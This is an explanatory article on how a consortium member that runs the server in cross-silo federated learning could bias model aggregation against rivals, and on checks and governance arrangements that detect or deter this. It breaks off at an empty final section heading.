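# Biased aggregation in federated learning when a participant runs the server: how to detect and deter it

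## How federated averaging works and what the server's operator controls

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with several owners. Each owner, or participant, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines these changes, called updates, into one shared model, and the process repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for training on mobile phones. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since used the method for joint projects in which privacy law or commercial secrecy keeps them from pooling their records.

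Federated learning removes the need to share raw data, but one organisation, the operator, controls the server that combines the participants' model updates. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". On phones, the operator is the technology company that supplies the software. In a consortium of companies, it may be one of the participants, and the others then have to trust calculations that a competitor performs out of their sight.

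### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey of the field, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects the participants for the round.
2. The server sends them the current model and the program for training it.
3. Each participant trains the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent (many small adjustments, each of which lowers the model's error on a few examples), and returns its update.
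4. The server combines the updates. It may stop waiting for late ones once enough have arrived.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, which becomes the starting point of the next round.

The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the 2016 paper:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the shared model after round $t$, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model participant $k$ has after training on its own data. $K$ is the number of participants in the round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples participant $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total number they all hold. The fraction $n_k/n$ is participant $k$'s weight. Three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 scans would have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

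The weights add up to one, so the same rule also works on updates. If $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ is the update of participant $k$, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

The weights $n_k/n$ follow from the goal of training, which is to minimize the average error over all the examples together. If $F_k(w)$ is the average error of model $w$ on participant $k$'s data, this overall average is the sum of the $F_k(w)$ weighted by $n_k/n$, so every example counts the same whoever holds it. If each participant takes a single step of gradient descent on all its data, the weighted average of the resulting models is exactly the model that one step on the pooled data would produce. Participants normally take many steps before they report, to save communication, so the match is only approximate.

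Averaging also depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the networks started from different random parameters, averaging their parameters produced a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the averaged model had a significantly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Participants therefore rely on the server for the model it sends out in step 2 as well as for the averaging in step 4.

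Weighting by data size is a convention, and other rules exist. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (Zheng, Lai and colleagues, 2022) describes a round in which every participant has the same weight, $1/K$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) proposes learning the weights during training, partly to suppress malicious participants. The weights also matter commercially, and *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026) models an organisation's benefit from the joint project as a curve that flattens as its weight grows.

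### Phones and organisations

The same formula is used in two settings. In cross-device learning, the participants are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues put the population at up to ten billion, from which the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round. A given device will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of those picked drop out. In cross-silo learning, the participants are organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, that know each other's identities. They are almost always available, and each can take part in every round.

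Phone owners do not compete over a keyboard model, and none of them owns the server. Organisations in the same industry often do compete, and they join federated training because they want a model for the same task. Avent and colleagues note that such participants may worry about helping a competitor who contributes less but receives the same model.

One of these competitors may well run the server. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo projects, mostly in healthcare and finance. In every deployment they heard about, one trusted party coordinated the project and handled both the contracts and the aggregation. A participant usually led the consortium, although software platforms sometimes shared the work. Legal contracts governed all the projects. These let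 the other participants retaliate after an attack but, as Kuo and colleagues point out, don't defend against the attack itself. The interviews show that this arrangement is normal, though 21 are too few to establish how common it is worldwide.

The interviews also suggest that such consortia tend to form among organisations of similar size, since fair shares are then easier to define. One interviewee at a financial firm reported that outside partners wanted to talk only to the coordinating firm, not to each other. Such partners have no ready way to compare what the server sent each of them.

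### Four firms and one parameter

In this example, firms A, B, C and D train a model together and hold equal amounts of data, so each has a weight of 0.25. A also runs the server. B is A's partner, and C and D are their rivals. In one round, the four firms' updates to a single parameter are as follows.

| Firm | Role | Update | Weight | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | participant and operator | +2 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
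| B | partner of A | +2 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| C | rival | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| D | rival | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Honest average | | | | +0.50 |

If the parameter was 3.0 before the round, every firm should start the next round with 3.5. Training on A's and B's data raises the parameter, and training on C's and D's data lowers it. The honest average is a compromise that no firm would have chosen alone.

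A sees all four updates. C sees only its own update, −1, and the average A announces. If A announces 0.5, C can work out that the other three updates add up to 3. If A announced 1.0 instead, C would get a total of 5 and would see nothing in an ordinary round to show that this was wrong.

### Hiding the updates from the server

*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) emphasises that the server is the only party with access to every individual update. This is a privacy problem even when the average is correct, because updates can reveal the data used to compute them. McMahan and colleagues point out that, for a simple text model, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words a person typed.

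The usual remedy is secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed the version that most later work builds on in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, the mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum.

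In the four-firm example, a mask that C shared with A would hide nothing from A, so only the masks between B, C and D matter. Suppose B and C agree on 37, B and D on 58, and C and D on 14.

| Firm | Update | Masks | Number sent to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +2 | +37 +58 | 97 |
| C | −1 | −37 +14 | −24 |
| D | −1 | −58 −14 | −73 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A receives 97, −24 and −73, which add up to 0, the true sum of the three updates. It adds its own +2 and divides by four to get 0.5. The real protocol does this for every parameter and calculates modulo a fixed number (numbers wrap around, as on a clock face), so that each masked value is equally likely to be anything in the range. When participants hold different amounts of data, they can multiply their updates by their averaging weights before masking. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi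 and Toorani, 2026) does this for hospitals that train on brain recordings.

Most of the protocol's complexity comes from handling dropout, when a participant fails to deliver its update. If D drops out after the others have applied their masks, A receives 97 and −24, which sum to 73 instead of 1 because the masks 58 and 14 no longer cancel. Each firm therefore splits its secret key into shares beforehand and gives them to the others. If enough firms send A their shares of D's key, A can rebuild D's masks and remove them.

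With this repair alone, A could receive D's −73, claim that D had dropped out, collect the shares, rebuild the masks and recover D's update of −1. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by adding a second, private mask to every update. For each firm, the others release shares of either its key or its private mask, never both. In the version meant for dishonest servers, the firms also sign the list of those that delivered updates, so A cannot tell B that D has dropped out and tell C that it has not.

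Masking moderately increases the data each participant sends. With 1,024 participants and updates of about a million 16-bit values, each participant transmits 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking. The same formula gives about 1.13 times for four firms. *DisAgg* (2026) attributes the protocol's main drawback to the number of pairs of participants, which grows with the square of the number of participants, but four firms form only six pairs.

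Bonawitz and colleagues prove that the inputs of honest participants stay private, but not that the published result is correct. A can remove the masks, obtain the right sum and then announce a different number.

### Curious, deviating and colluding operators

How much protection a consortium needs depends on what it expects the operator to do. Three of the types of adversary in the security literature are relevant here.

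A curious operator follows the agreed rule but tries to learn what it can from the messages that pass through its server. Most papers call it "honest-but-curious" or "semi-honest". If A is merely curious, the average is 0.5 and the only risk is what A learns about C and D. Masking is a good defense against this operator.

Papers usually call an operator that breaks the rule "malicious". Rajabi and Toorani describe a server that leaves participants out, shows them inconsistent lists of who took part, or returns a wrong result. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) adds tampering with intermediate steps, such as the scores that decide which updates look suspicious. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) also warns of backdoors,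 which are hidden behaviours that a chosen input triggers.

A colluding operator cooperates secretly with one or more participants. It can also be curious or deviating, and it knows everything its partners know. Suppose B tells A its update and its masks, 37 and 58. A can then strip these masks from the messages of C and D, which leaves 13 and −15. The last mask, 14, still hides the individual updates, but the two numbers add up to −2, so A and B know that their rivals want to lower the parameter by 1 on average. This is consistent with the guarantee that Bonawitz and colleagues prove, which is that a server and its accomplices learn only the sum of the other participants' inputs.

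Even this guarantee is fragile in a small consortium. If A and B follow the protocol but pool what they see, and the protocol can finish with three firms, they learn C's update when D drops out, because it is the only honest input left in the sum. If A and B may also deviate from the protocol, the proof requires that $2t > n + c$, where $t$ is the number of firms that must respond in the last step, $n$ is the number of participants and $c$ is the number of dishonest ones. A counts as a dishonest participant because it trains as well as running the server. With $n = 4$ and $c = 2$, $t$ must be 4, so any firm can stop the round by not responding.

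Much of the research assumes that these problems don't arise. *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (Shi, Yu and Leung, 2021) lists as a fundamental assumption of the field that the server and the participants are self-interested, and as a common simplifying assumption that the server is trustworthy when it selects participants and distributes rewards. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026), which deals with cross-silo projects, assumes selfish participants, a server that follows the protocol, and no collusion. These assumptions are compatible if a neutral party runs the server, but they contradict each other if A runs it, because the selfish participant and the trustworthy server are then the same company.

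### The operator's decisions

In an ordinary round without further safeguards, the operator of the server decides:

- Who takes part. The server selects the participants for each round, and in many consortia the operator also handles the admission of new members.
- Which updates count. The operator sets the deadline after which an update is too late, and runs any filter that removes updates that look faulty or malicious.
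- With what weight each update counts. The operator applies the weights and often relies on data sizes that the participants report themselves. Masking limits this power, since A cannot rescale C's update separately if it sees only a sum.
- What the server sends back. The participants receive a finished model, and without the other updates they cannot recompute it.
- To whom the server sends it. Every participant gets its copy from the server individually, and nothing in the averaging formula guarantees that the copies are the same or that they arrive at the same time.

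## Ways an operator can favour some participants

In the four-firm example, firm A competes with C and D, so it gains if the average moves from the honest 0.5 towards +2, the update that A and B each computed. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey, argues for trusting the operator because a rational manager has no interest in damaging the model. This is reasonable for a company that only wants one good model, but it does not hold for A, which can gain without damaging anything.

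### Changed weights

The simplest method is to give A and B a larger share. If A applies weights of 0.35 to itself and B and 0.15 to C and D, the average is

$$0.35 \times 2 + 0.35 \times 2 - 0.15 \times 1 - 0.15 \times 1 = 1.1$$

which is more than twice the honest value.

A can do this secretly by announcing equal weights and applying others. The announced average then does not match the announced weights, so a check that covers all four updates would expose the error. A and B can also do it with openly announced weights, by overstating how much data they hold. Suppose each firm holds 300 examples, but A and B each report 700. The agreed formula then gives A and B weights of 700/2,000 = 0.35 each and the other two firms 300/2,000 = 0.15 each. The average of 1.1 follows without any arithmetic error, so the only evidence of the overstatement is in A's and B's own databases.

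Masking does not prevent this form of bias if A has a partner. With B's help, A knows that C's and D's updates add up to −2, and multiplying this sum by 0.15 gives the −0.3 in the formula above.

### Omitted updates

If A leaves out D's update and divides by three, the average is (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1.0. A and B gain, D loses its influence on the round, and C loses the only other firm whose data lowers the parameter. A can claim to the others that D's update arrived too late. D has its own record of sending it but, without a signed receipt, cannot prove the update arrived in time. Organisations rarely drop out, so repeated dropouts by the same firm should arouse suspicion.

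An operator that selects the participants for each round can also favour some of them at that stage, before any updates are averaged. *Lotto* (2024) describes a server that selects enough colluding participants to form a majority, and *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) considers a server that manipulates the selection but otherwise follows the rules. Both papers are about privacy, because a server that colludes with most of the selected participants can isolate an honest participant's update. The same selection would also bias the average towards the colluding participants. In a small consortium where everyone trains in every round, the operator has less opportunity to do this.

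Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, tested an attack in which the server excludes some participants. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they excluded participants whose data included trucks, and the resulting model was poor at recognising trucks. The server doesn't need to know in advance who holds which data, because it can try different exclusions and keep the model that suits it best. In their setting, it has to restart protected hardware for each attempt, but an ordinary server that sees the individual updates can compute the average for each possible exclusion.

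### Invented participants

A can also register a fifth participant that has no data and always sends what A wants. If it sends +2 and all five have equal weight, the average is (2 + 2 − 1 − 1 + 2)/5 = 0.8. This method has a smaller effect than the others because the added participant has only a fifth of the total weight. A would need three such participants to push the average above 1.1.

*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a server that registers fake participants, or takes control of real ones, to remove the masks from honest updates. Fake participants are easier to hide among millions of phones than in a consortium whose members know each other, where A would need a subsidiary or a friendly company with a plausible reason to join. Such a company can sign the contract and send updates in the right format, so only a check of its ownership and data would expose it.

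How a firm can gain extra influence depends on the weighting rule. If all participants have equal weight, a firm can double its influence by joining as two companies. If weights are proportional to data size, splitting gains it nothing, but it can gain influence by overstating how much data it has.

### Updates shaped to order

A can leave the aggregation entirely honest and show the other firms' updates to B before B sends its own. The 2020 survey observes that a participant with access to the others' updates could replace the shared model trivially. If B wants the average of $K$ updates to be $m$, it sends

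$$K m - (\text{sum of the other updates})$$

The other three updates are +2, −1 and −1, which add up to 0. To make the average 1.1, B sends 4 × 1.1 − 0 = 4.4, and the server correctly computes (2 + 4.4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.1. To make it 2, B would send 8.

B's update is now more than twice as large as A's, so a limit on update size would block it or force B to send a smaller one. Secure aggregation also helps, because C's and D's private masks stay in place until the list of delivered updates is final. But only A and B know what B sent, so once A has the total, the two can agree to say that B's update was 4.4 all along, unless B had to commit to a number beforehand.

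### Why one check is not enough

| Manipulation | Average | What is false | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Nothing | – |
| Weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 | 1.1 | The weights, or the data sizes behind them | Weights fixed in advance and an audit of data sizes |
| D's update omitted | 1.0 | The claim that D dropped out | A receipt for every update |
| Fifth participant sends +2 | 0.8 | The participant | A check of each member's identity and data |
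| B sends 4.4 | 1.1 | B's update, but not the calculation | Updates fixed before anyone sees another, and a size limit |

A mathematical proof that the published average follows from the submitted updates would let C detect if A announced equal weights but applied others. The proof would still be valid for an average of 1.0 over A, B and C, because D's update is not among those submitted. It would also be valid for the average of 0.8 over five participants and for the 1.1 that includes B's 4.4.

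The other checks also have gaps. Weights fixed in advance don't stop B from sending 4.4. A size limit doesn't stop a fake participant from sending +2, and a receipt for D's update doesn't show whether B's is honest. The average alone doesn't show which method A used, since changed weights and a shaped update both give 1.1. A consortium therefore has to check the weights, the list of members, the delivery of updates and the updates themselves, as well as the sum, because A needs only one of these to be unprotected.

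### Filters that treat rivals as outliers

Many projects filter the updates before averaging them, to remove faulty or malicious ones. *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) describes a filter called FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small trusted dataset of its own and uses the resulting update as a reference. The server weights each participant's update by its cosine similarity to the reference, which is +1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Updates with negative similarity get a weight of zero.

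If A computes the reference from its own data, the reference is positive. A and B then score +1, C and D score −1, and the average is (2 + 2)/2 = 2.0. A has followed the rule, but its choice of reference data has biased the average to exactly what A and B want. The effect would normally be weaker in a real model with millions of parameters, because the updates of honest rivals would rarely point in the opposite direction on all of them.

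A dishonest operator can also falsify the scores or move the threshold for exclusion, as Lesaignoux and colleagues note. Rance and Svoboda (2023), in *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning*, point out that filters which remove deviating updates work against fairness, because updates from unusual data are the most likely to look malicious. If C serves a different group of customers from A and B, its honest updates will differ from theirs, so the operator can pass off a deliberate exclusion as normal filtering.

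Biased filtering leaves evidence in the scores, the threshold and the reference data, if the operator has to keep them. Lesaignoux and colleagues conceal which updates the filter rejected, and how many, so that attackers cannot learn how close to the threshold they can go. With this design, an excluded rival has to rely on a proof that the operator applied the filter correctly.

### Unequal copies of the model

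*PRoVeFL* (2026) includes servers that send incorrect models back to participants among its threats. In the example, A could compute the correct new value of 3.5, share it with B, and send C and D the old value of 3.0. It could also send them the right model a few weeks late. A and B would have the better product first. (Different models can also serve to extract private data.)

An operator can give participants unequal models without cheating. Kairouz and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, discuss matching the quality of each participant's model to its contribution, particularly where participants compete. This is bias only if the agreement promises everyone the same model.

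A difference between two files that should be identical is unusually clear evidence, but somebody has to compare them. C and D would find no difference between their copies, because A sent both the same outdated model. They would have to compare their copies with that of B, A's partner, or check them against the correct average. If A instead sends the correct model late, the delivery times are the only evidence.

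Sending C and D worse models during training hurts A, because they start their next round from a poor model and their updates become less useful. In the last round, A no longer needs anything from them, so it can send them worse models without this drawback.

### Skewed contribution scores

Some consortia divide money or other benefits according to contribution scores, which estimate how much each participant's updates improved the model. In a simple method called leave-one-out, a participant's score is the model's quality with everyone's updates minus its quality without that participant's. Whoever chooses the test data greatly influences the scores.

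Suppose that quality depends on how close the parameter is to the value that best fits the test data. The parameter was 3.0 before the round. With all four updates, it becomes 3.5. Without A's, the other three average 0 and it stays at 3.0. Without D's, it becomes 4.0. Two test sets give opposite scores:

| Value that best fits the test data | Error with all four | Error without A | Error without D | A's score | D's score |
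|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

On the first test set, A deserves a reward and D has harmed the project. On the second, the results are reversed. The model is the same in both cases, so no test of it would reveal the bias. C and D would have to examine the test data and the scoring method.

An operator could also propose the aggregation rule that gives it the best contribution score. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) compared federated averaging with rules designed for uneven data or malicious participants. These rules substantially changed the scores under several scoring methods, even without a dishonest participant. Pejo and colleagues also designed two attacks by participants, one that raises the attacker's own score and one that lowers a chosen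 rival's. Both worked in a variety of settings, and they are hard to notice because they aim to leave the model's performance largely intact.

### Experiments with participants that seek an advantage

The four studies below measure how much a self-interested party can gain, but their attackers are participants, not operators. Two of the studies use CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as test cases.

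**SelfishAttack.** *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and Gong, 2023) studies training without a server, where each participant sends its model to all the others and averages the models it receives. In its example, banks jointly train models to detect fraud, and some secretly cooperate so that their own models detect more of it. These selfish banks send honest models to each other and doctored ones to the rest.

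The attackers want their rivals' models to be worse but not useless, because they learn from these models in the next round. For each rival $i$, they therefore try to minimize

$$\|w_i - \hat{w}_i\|^2 - \lambda \|w_i - \tilde{w}_i\|^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the rival's model after averaging, $\hat{w}_i$ is its model before averaging, and $\tilde{w}_i$ is the model it would have got by averaging with honest participants only. The first term keeps the rival's model close to what it learned by itself, the second pushes it away from the honest average, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $\lambda$ is zero, the attackers' ideal is for averaging to leave the rival's model unchanged, so that the rival learns nothing from the others.

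In the NeurIPS 2025 version, Jia and colleagues tested the attack with 20 participants, six of them selfish. Besides CIFAR-10, they used FEMNIST (handwritten characters) and Sent140 (the sentiment of short texts). The attackers began only when training had nearly stopped improving the models. For federated averaging, $\lambda$ was zero. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the trimmed mean, each participant drops the highest and lowest values of every parameter before averaging.

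| Dataset and rule | All honest | Six selfish | Other 14 | Other 14, each training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, federated averaging | 62.7 | 47.5 | 32.6 | 30.7 |
| FEMNIST, federated averaging | 79.0 | 69.7 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| Sent140, federated averaging | 79.1 | 79.9 | 64.7 | 63.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 64.4 | 59.7 | 48.4 | 30.7 |

Under federated averaging, the selfish participants led their rivals by 12 to 15 percentage points, and the rivals did at most three points better than they would have alone. But the attack also hurt the attackers on CIFAR-10, where they reached 47.5%, compared with 62.7% if everyone had been honest and 50.5% if the six had trained only with each other. With the trimmed mean, they lost less than five points and still led by 11.

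Rules designed to resist manipulation sometimes reduced the lead but never removed it. With five further rules on CIFAR-10, the lead ranged from 6.9 points for FLTrust to 18.9 for Krum, which adopts the single model closest to its neighbours.

In FedThief, Zhang and Ye used a central server and 50 participants with equal shares of similar data. Attackers made up 20% or 40% of the participants. They sent the server distorted updates to harm the shared model and secretly trained a private model together. Each attacker then combined the private model's predictions with those of two other models, one that followed the shared model and one that estimated the damage.

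With 20% attackers, the advantage was at most 4.3 points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), it was below one point and sometimes negative. With 40%, it reached 35 points on CIFAR-10 in the most extreme case, where accuracy fell from 59.4% without an attack to 16.2% for the shared model and 51.6% for the attackers' model. On CIFAR-10, the attackers always did worse than they would have in an honest project, and their advantage came from harming the others more than themselves.

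**Dictator participants.** Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, showed how one participant can erase everyone else's influence. In their setting, the server adds up the participants' gradients, which are the updates from a single training step. The attacker keeps a private copy of the model as it would be if the attacker had trained alone. In round $t$ it sends

$$M_t = g_t - h_{t-1}$$

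where $g_t$ is its own gradient, computed on the private copy, and $h_{t-1}$ is the sum of the others' gradients from the previous round. It works out $h_{t-1}$ from the change in the shared model, so it never needs to see an individual update. It does need the learning rate (the factor by which the server scales each step), but it can estimate that in a single round by sending a huge number.

Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri tested this with five participants, each of which held two of the ten classes. In normal training on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy on each participant's data ranged from 13% to 53%. With one dictator, accuracy was 65% to 77% on the dictator's data and 0% on everyone else's. The split exaggerates the effect, because nobody else held the dictator's classes and the final model had learned nothing about the other classes. The attack still worked when the server dropped a random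 participant in each round. Clipping, which limits the size of each update, stopped a single dictator, but when three of the five participants were dictators, accuracy on the other two participants' CIFAR-10 data was still 0% and 1.6%.

Dictators can also cheat each other. In another experiment, one of two partners secretly prepared its own copy of the model and erased the other's contribution in round 10. A could betray B in a similar way if they collude.

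**Attacks on fairness.** Rance and Svoboda considered an attacker that wants the shared model to work well only on certain kinds of data. In their example, several pharmaceutical companies train a model to predict how drugs interact with their targets, and one company wants the model to favour a drug it owns. The attacker trains on the favoured data to get the update it wants, then applies the formula that produced B's 4.4. It cannot see the other updates, so it predicts them by training on representative data of its own.

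Rance and Svoboda tested a single attacker among 3, 10 or 30 participants on CIFAR-10, with two of the ten classes favoured. With ten participants and no attack, the model's accuracy was 94% on the favoured classes and 90% on the rest. After an attack that began in round 80, it was 92% on the favoured classes and 0.7% on the rest. The attacker gained no accuracy on its favoured classes, and they say that training alone would be a more efficient way to improve it. The attacker benefits only because its competitors receive a bad model.

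### What carries over to an operator

An operator's first advantage over these attackers is that it may see the other participants' updates. A dictator can cancel the others' gradients only a round later, after they have changed the model, but an operator that sees the updates can cancel them in the same round. It also doesn't need to predict them, as Rance and Svoboda's attacker must. They attribute that attacker's better results with three participants to more reliable predictions. Secure aggregation removes much of the operator's advantage, but not all of it if A has a partner.

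The operator also runs the defenses. Clipping, the median and the trimmed mean limit what a participant can achieve because someone other than that participant applies them. If A runs the server, it can skip them for its own update or announce a different result. Evidence that these defenses work against other participants therefore doesn't show that they work against an operator, unless the others can check that A applied them.

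Finally, an operator can avoid the harm to its own model that the attackers suffered in SelfishAttack and FedThief. It can aggregate honestly until the end of training, then keep the best model and give its rivals a worse one. No experiment above measured this, but the operator can do it because it controls the last step.

The sizes of these advantages do not carry over to other settings. They depend on the number of attackers and how much the participants' data differ, and they were measured on small benchmark tasks. A sensible operator would also avoid the most dramatic results, because a firm that tests a model on its own data and gets 0% will notice at once. A is more likely to want a lead of two or three points, which C and D could attribute to their data. The experiments measure how much damage an attacker can do, but give much less evidence of how much it could do unnoticed.

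### Evidence from real consortia

All four studies are simulations on public data, so they show that an operator could favour itself, not that any operator has done so. Kuo and colleagues interviewed people about real projects, but asked about their roles, their use of federated learning and the obstacles to it. An interviewee whose firm had received a biased model might not know.

A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a small bias leaves few traces and the victims usually cannot see the records that would reveal it. There are also few projects where it could have come to light. One interviewee from a software platform said that large-scale successes were still scarce.

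There are also reasons to think that many operators behave well. Kuo and colleagues found that contracts cover the training protocol and the use of the model, with penalties for violations, and that the firms involved usually have an established relationship that cheating would put at risk. One interviewee described larger consortia in which an "inner circle" of experienced organisations leads and an outer circle is happy to benefit. This can work well for everyone, but the outer circle depends on calculations it does not check.

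## Choosing who runs the server

Firm A could use so many methods in the four-firm example because it trained on its own data and also ran the server. A consortium can separate these roles before training starts. A neutral company, a university or public body, or an entity that the participants own jointly can run the server, or the participants can take turns running it. None of these choices removes every kind of bias, and an operator that is neutral when the firms sign the contract may not stay neutral.

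### A participant with shared control

Leaving the server with A is usually easiest, since A already has the staff and the business relationships. A could still carry out all the manipulations described in the previous section, but the consortium can limit A's authority without moving the server. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) describes consortia in which several members must sign a decision, such as admitting a new participant, before the software carries it out. If the four firms require three signatures, A and B cannot admit a fifth participant by themselves. However, any two firms can then block a change that the others need.

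Some consortia instead weight votes by data volume, computing resources or past participation. This would be a mistake here, because participants who inflate their figures could gain control of the rules as well as a larger share of the average. If A and B each report 700 examples instead of their real 300, they hold 1,400 of 2,000 votes, or 70%.

Shared approval also covers only decisions. A still does the arithmetic, and can still announce 1.1 when the honest average is 0.5.

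### A neutral company

Suppose N, a software company with no data and no competing product, runs the server for the four firms. A can no longer apply secret weights, drop D's update or send its rivals an old model. A and B can still overstate their data, and a friendly fifth firm can still join if N checks new members carelessly. B can still inflate its update, but without A's view of the other firms' updates it has to guess how much.

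N now has all the powers that A had, so the main remaining danger is that N colludes with a participant. *Global Outlier Detection in a Federated Learning Setting with Isolation Forest* (Malpetti and Azzimonti, 2024) analyses this danger for a related task, in which a server looks for unusual records in disguised data from several organisations. If the main server colludes with one of the organisations, the two can reconstruct everyone's data, although they cannot tell which record belongs to whom. Malpetti and Azzimonti call trust in this server the main limitation of their method.

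N's lack of data is also a weakness, because a filter such as FLTrust needs a reference dataset and contribution scores need a test set. If A supplies these datasets, it regains much of the influence it lost by not running the server.

A neutral company can acquire an interest in several ways, and the drug industry has examples of three. One is investment. Owkin, a French AI company, managed the central machine-learning account of MELLODDY, a project in which ten drug companies trained models together from 2019 to 2022. In November 2021, Sanofi (2021) announced that it was buying $180 million of Owkin's equity, a stake that Reuters put at 10 to 15% (Rosemain, 2021). Sanofi was not one of the ten companies, so it had no copy of the model for Owkin to favour, and the purchase is not evidence of bias. But Sanofi competed with all ten, and it became a significant shareholder in their operator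 while the project was running.

An operator can also start selling its own product. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* describes a group of nine drug companies for which Apheris supplies the federated technology, and calls the supplier's role "neutral by design". In October 2026, Apheris launched Foundry, which lets drug companies test and adapt models on their own data and includes capabilities that Apheris already used in its networks. A network member that buys Foundry is therefore worth more to Apheris than one that does not.

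The third way is dependence on a large customer. Eli Lilly's TuneLab programme gives smaller companies access to its drug-discovery models. According to Tamarind Bio, another supplier to the programme, Rhino Federated Computing operates the federated learning environment. AWS names Rhino as the platform for both TuneLab and FAITE, a consortium that includes AbbVie, Amgen and AstraZeneca. Having several customers makes Rhino less dependent on any one of them, and a scandal in one project would endanger the others. A supplier with a single large customer has much less reason to refuse that customer a favour.

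### A university or public body

Malpetti and Azzimonti consider it reasonable to trust a server that belongs to a reputable academic institution, non-governmental organisation or foundation. Such a body has no product to protect and would lose a lot if it falsified results.

In medicine, though, universities often have hospitals, so a university that runs the server may also be a participant. The University of Pennsylvania, which led a federated study of brain tumour scans from 71 sites, treats patients itself. A university hospital may prefer a model that works best on its own patients, even if it never sells the model. The university may also have an interest in the outcome if a participant funds its laboratory or if its researchers start a company to sell the results.

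A public body may also be a less durable operator than a company, because grants end and researchers move. The consortium should therefore decide in advance who will keep the records after the project. A university that has deleted its logs can do little to help D in a dispute two years later, even if it ran the server honestly.

### A jointly owned entity

The four firms could set up a company, J, with its own staff, and each own 25% of it. No single firm could then give J instructions. Swift, a payment-messaging cooperative owned by its member banks, has this structure and has experimented with a group of banks on federated fraud detection.

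With equal shares, A and B cannot outvote C and D, but they would have three votes out of five if they brought in a friendly fifth owner. Decisions about the aggregation rule therefore need more votes than there are owners who might plausibly cooperate. The owners also need to check who runs the machines. If J saves money by hiring A's IT department to do it, A is in practice the operator again.

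J can also have a reason to disadvantage participants that don't own it, even though it is neutral between its owners. In a large consortium with an inner and an outer circle, like those Kuo and colleagues heard of, the inner circle might own J while the outer circle only sends updates. Setting up a company also takes time and money, which is hard to justify for a trial project.

### Taking turns

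NVFlare, Nvidia's open-source software for federated learning, has a mode called swarm learning. According to its *Security FAQ*, the software randomly picks one of the participating sites to combine the updates in each round.

Suppose that the firms' updates are the same in every round, and that A and B raise the average from 0.5 to 1.1 whenever one of them runs the server. With four firms taking turns, this happens in half of the rounds, so the average movement per round is 0.8, and rotation halves the bias from 0.6 to 0.3. If C and D cheated in the same way in their own rounds, with weights of 0.35 for themselves and 0.15 for A and B, they would produce −0.1. The two kinds of cheating would cancel out over many rounds, but only because the two pairs are equally large, and the parameter would still jump up and down.

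Rotation can also help participants detect bias. When C runs the server, it sees the updates from A and B, and it can compare how the model moves in its own rounds with how it moves in theirs. Real updates vary from round to round, so C would need many rounds to tell a bias of this size from chance.

This approach has two drawbacks. Without masking, every firm eventually sees its rivals' updates. And in swarm learning, the final model stays at the site that ran the last round, which is the best position for an operator that wants to keep a good model and pass on a worse one. There is an even chance that this site is A or B. The draw therefore has to use a method whose result no firm can predict or influence, and the other firms need a way to recompute the last round.

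### The case for trusting the operator

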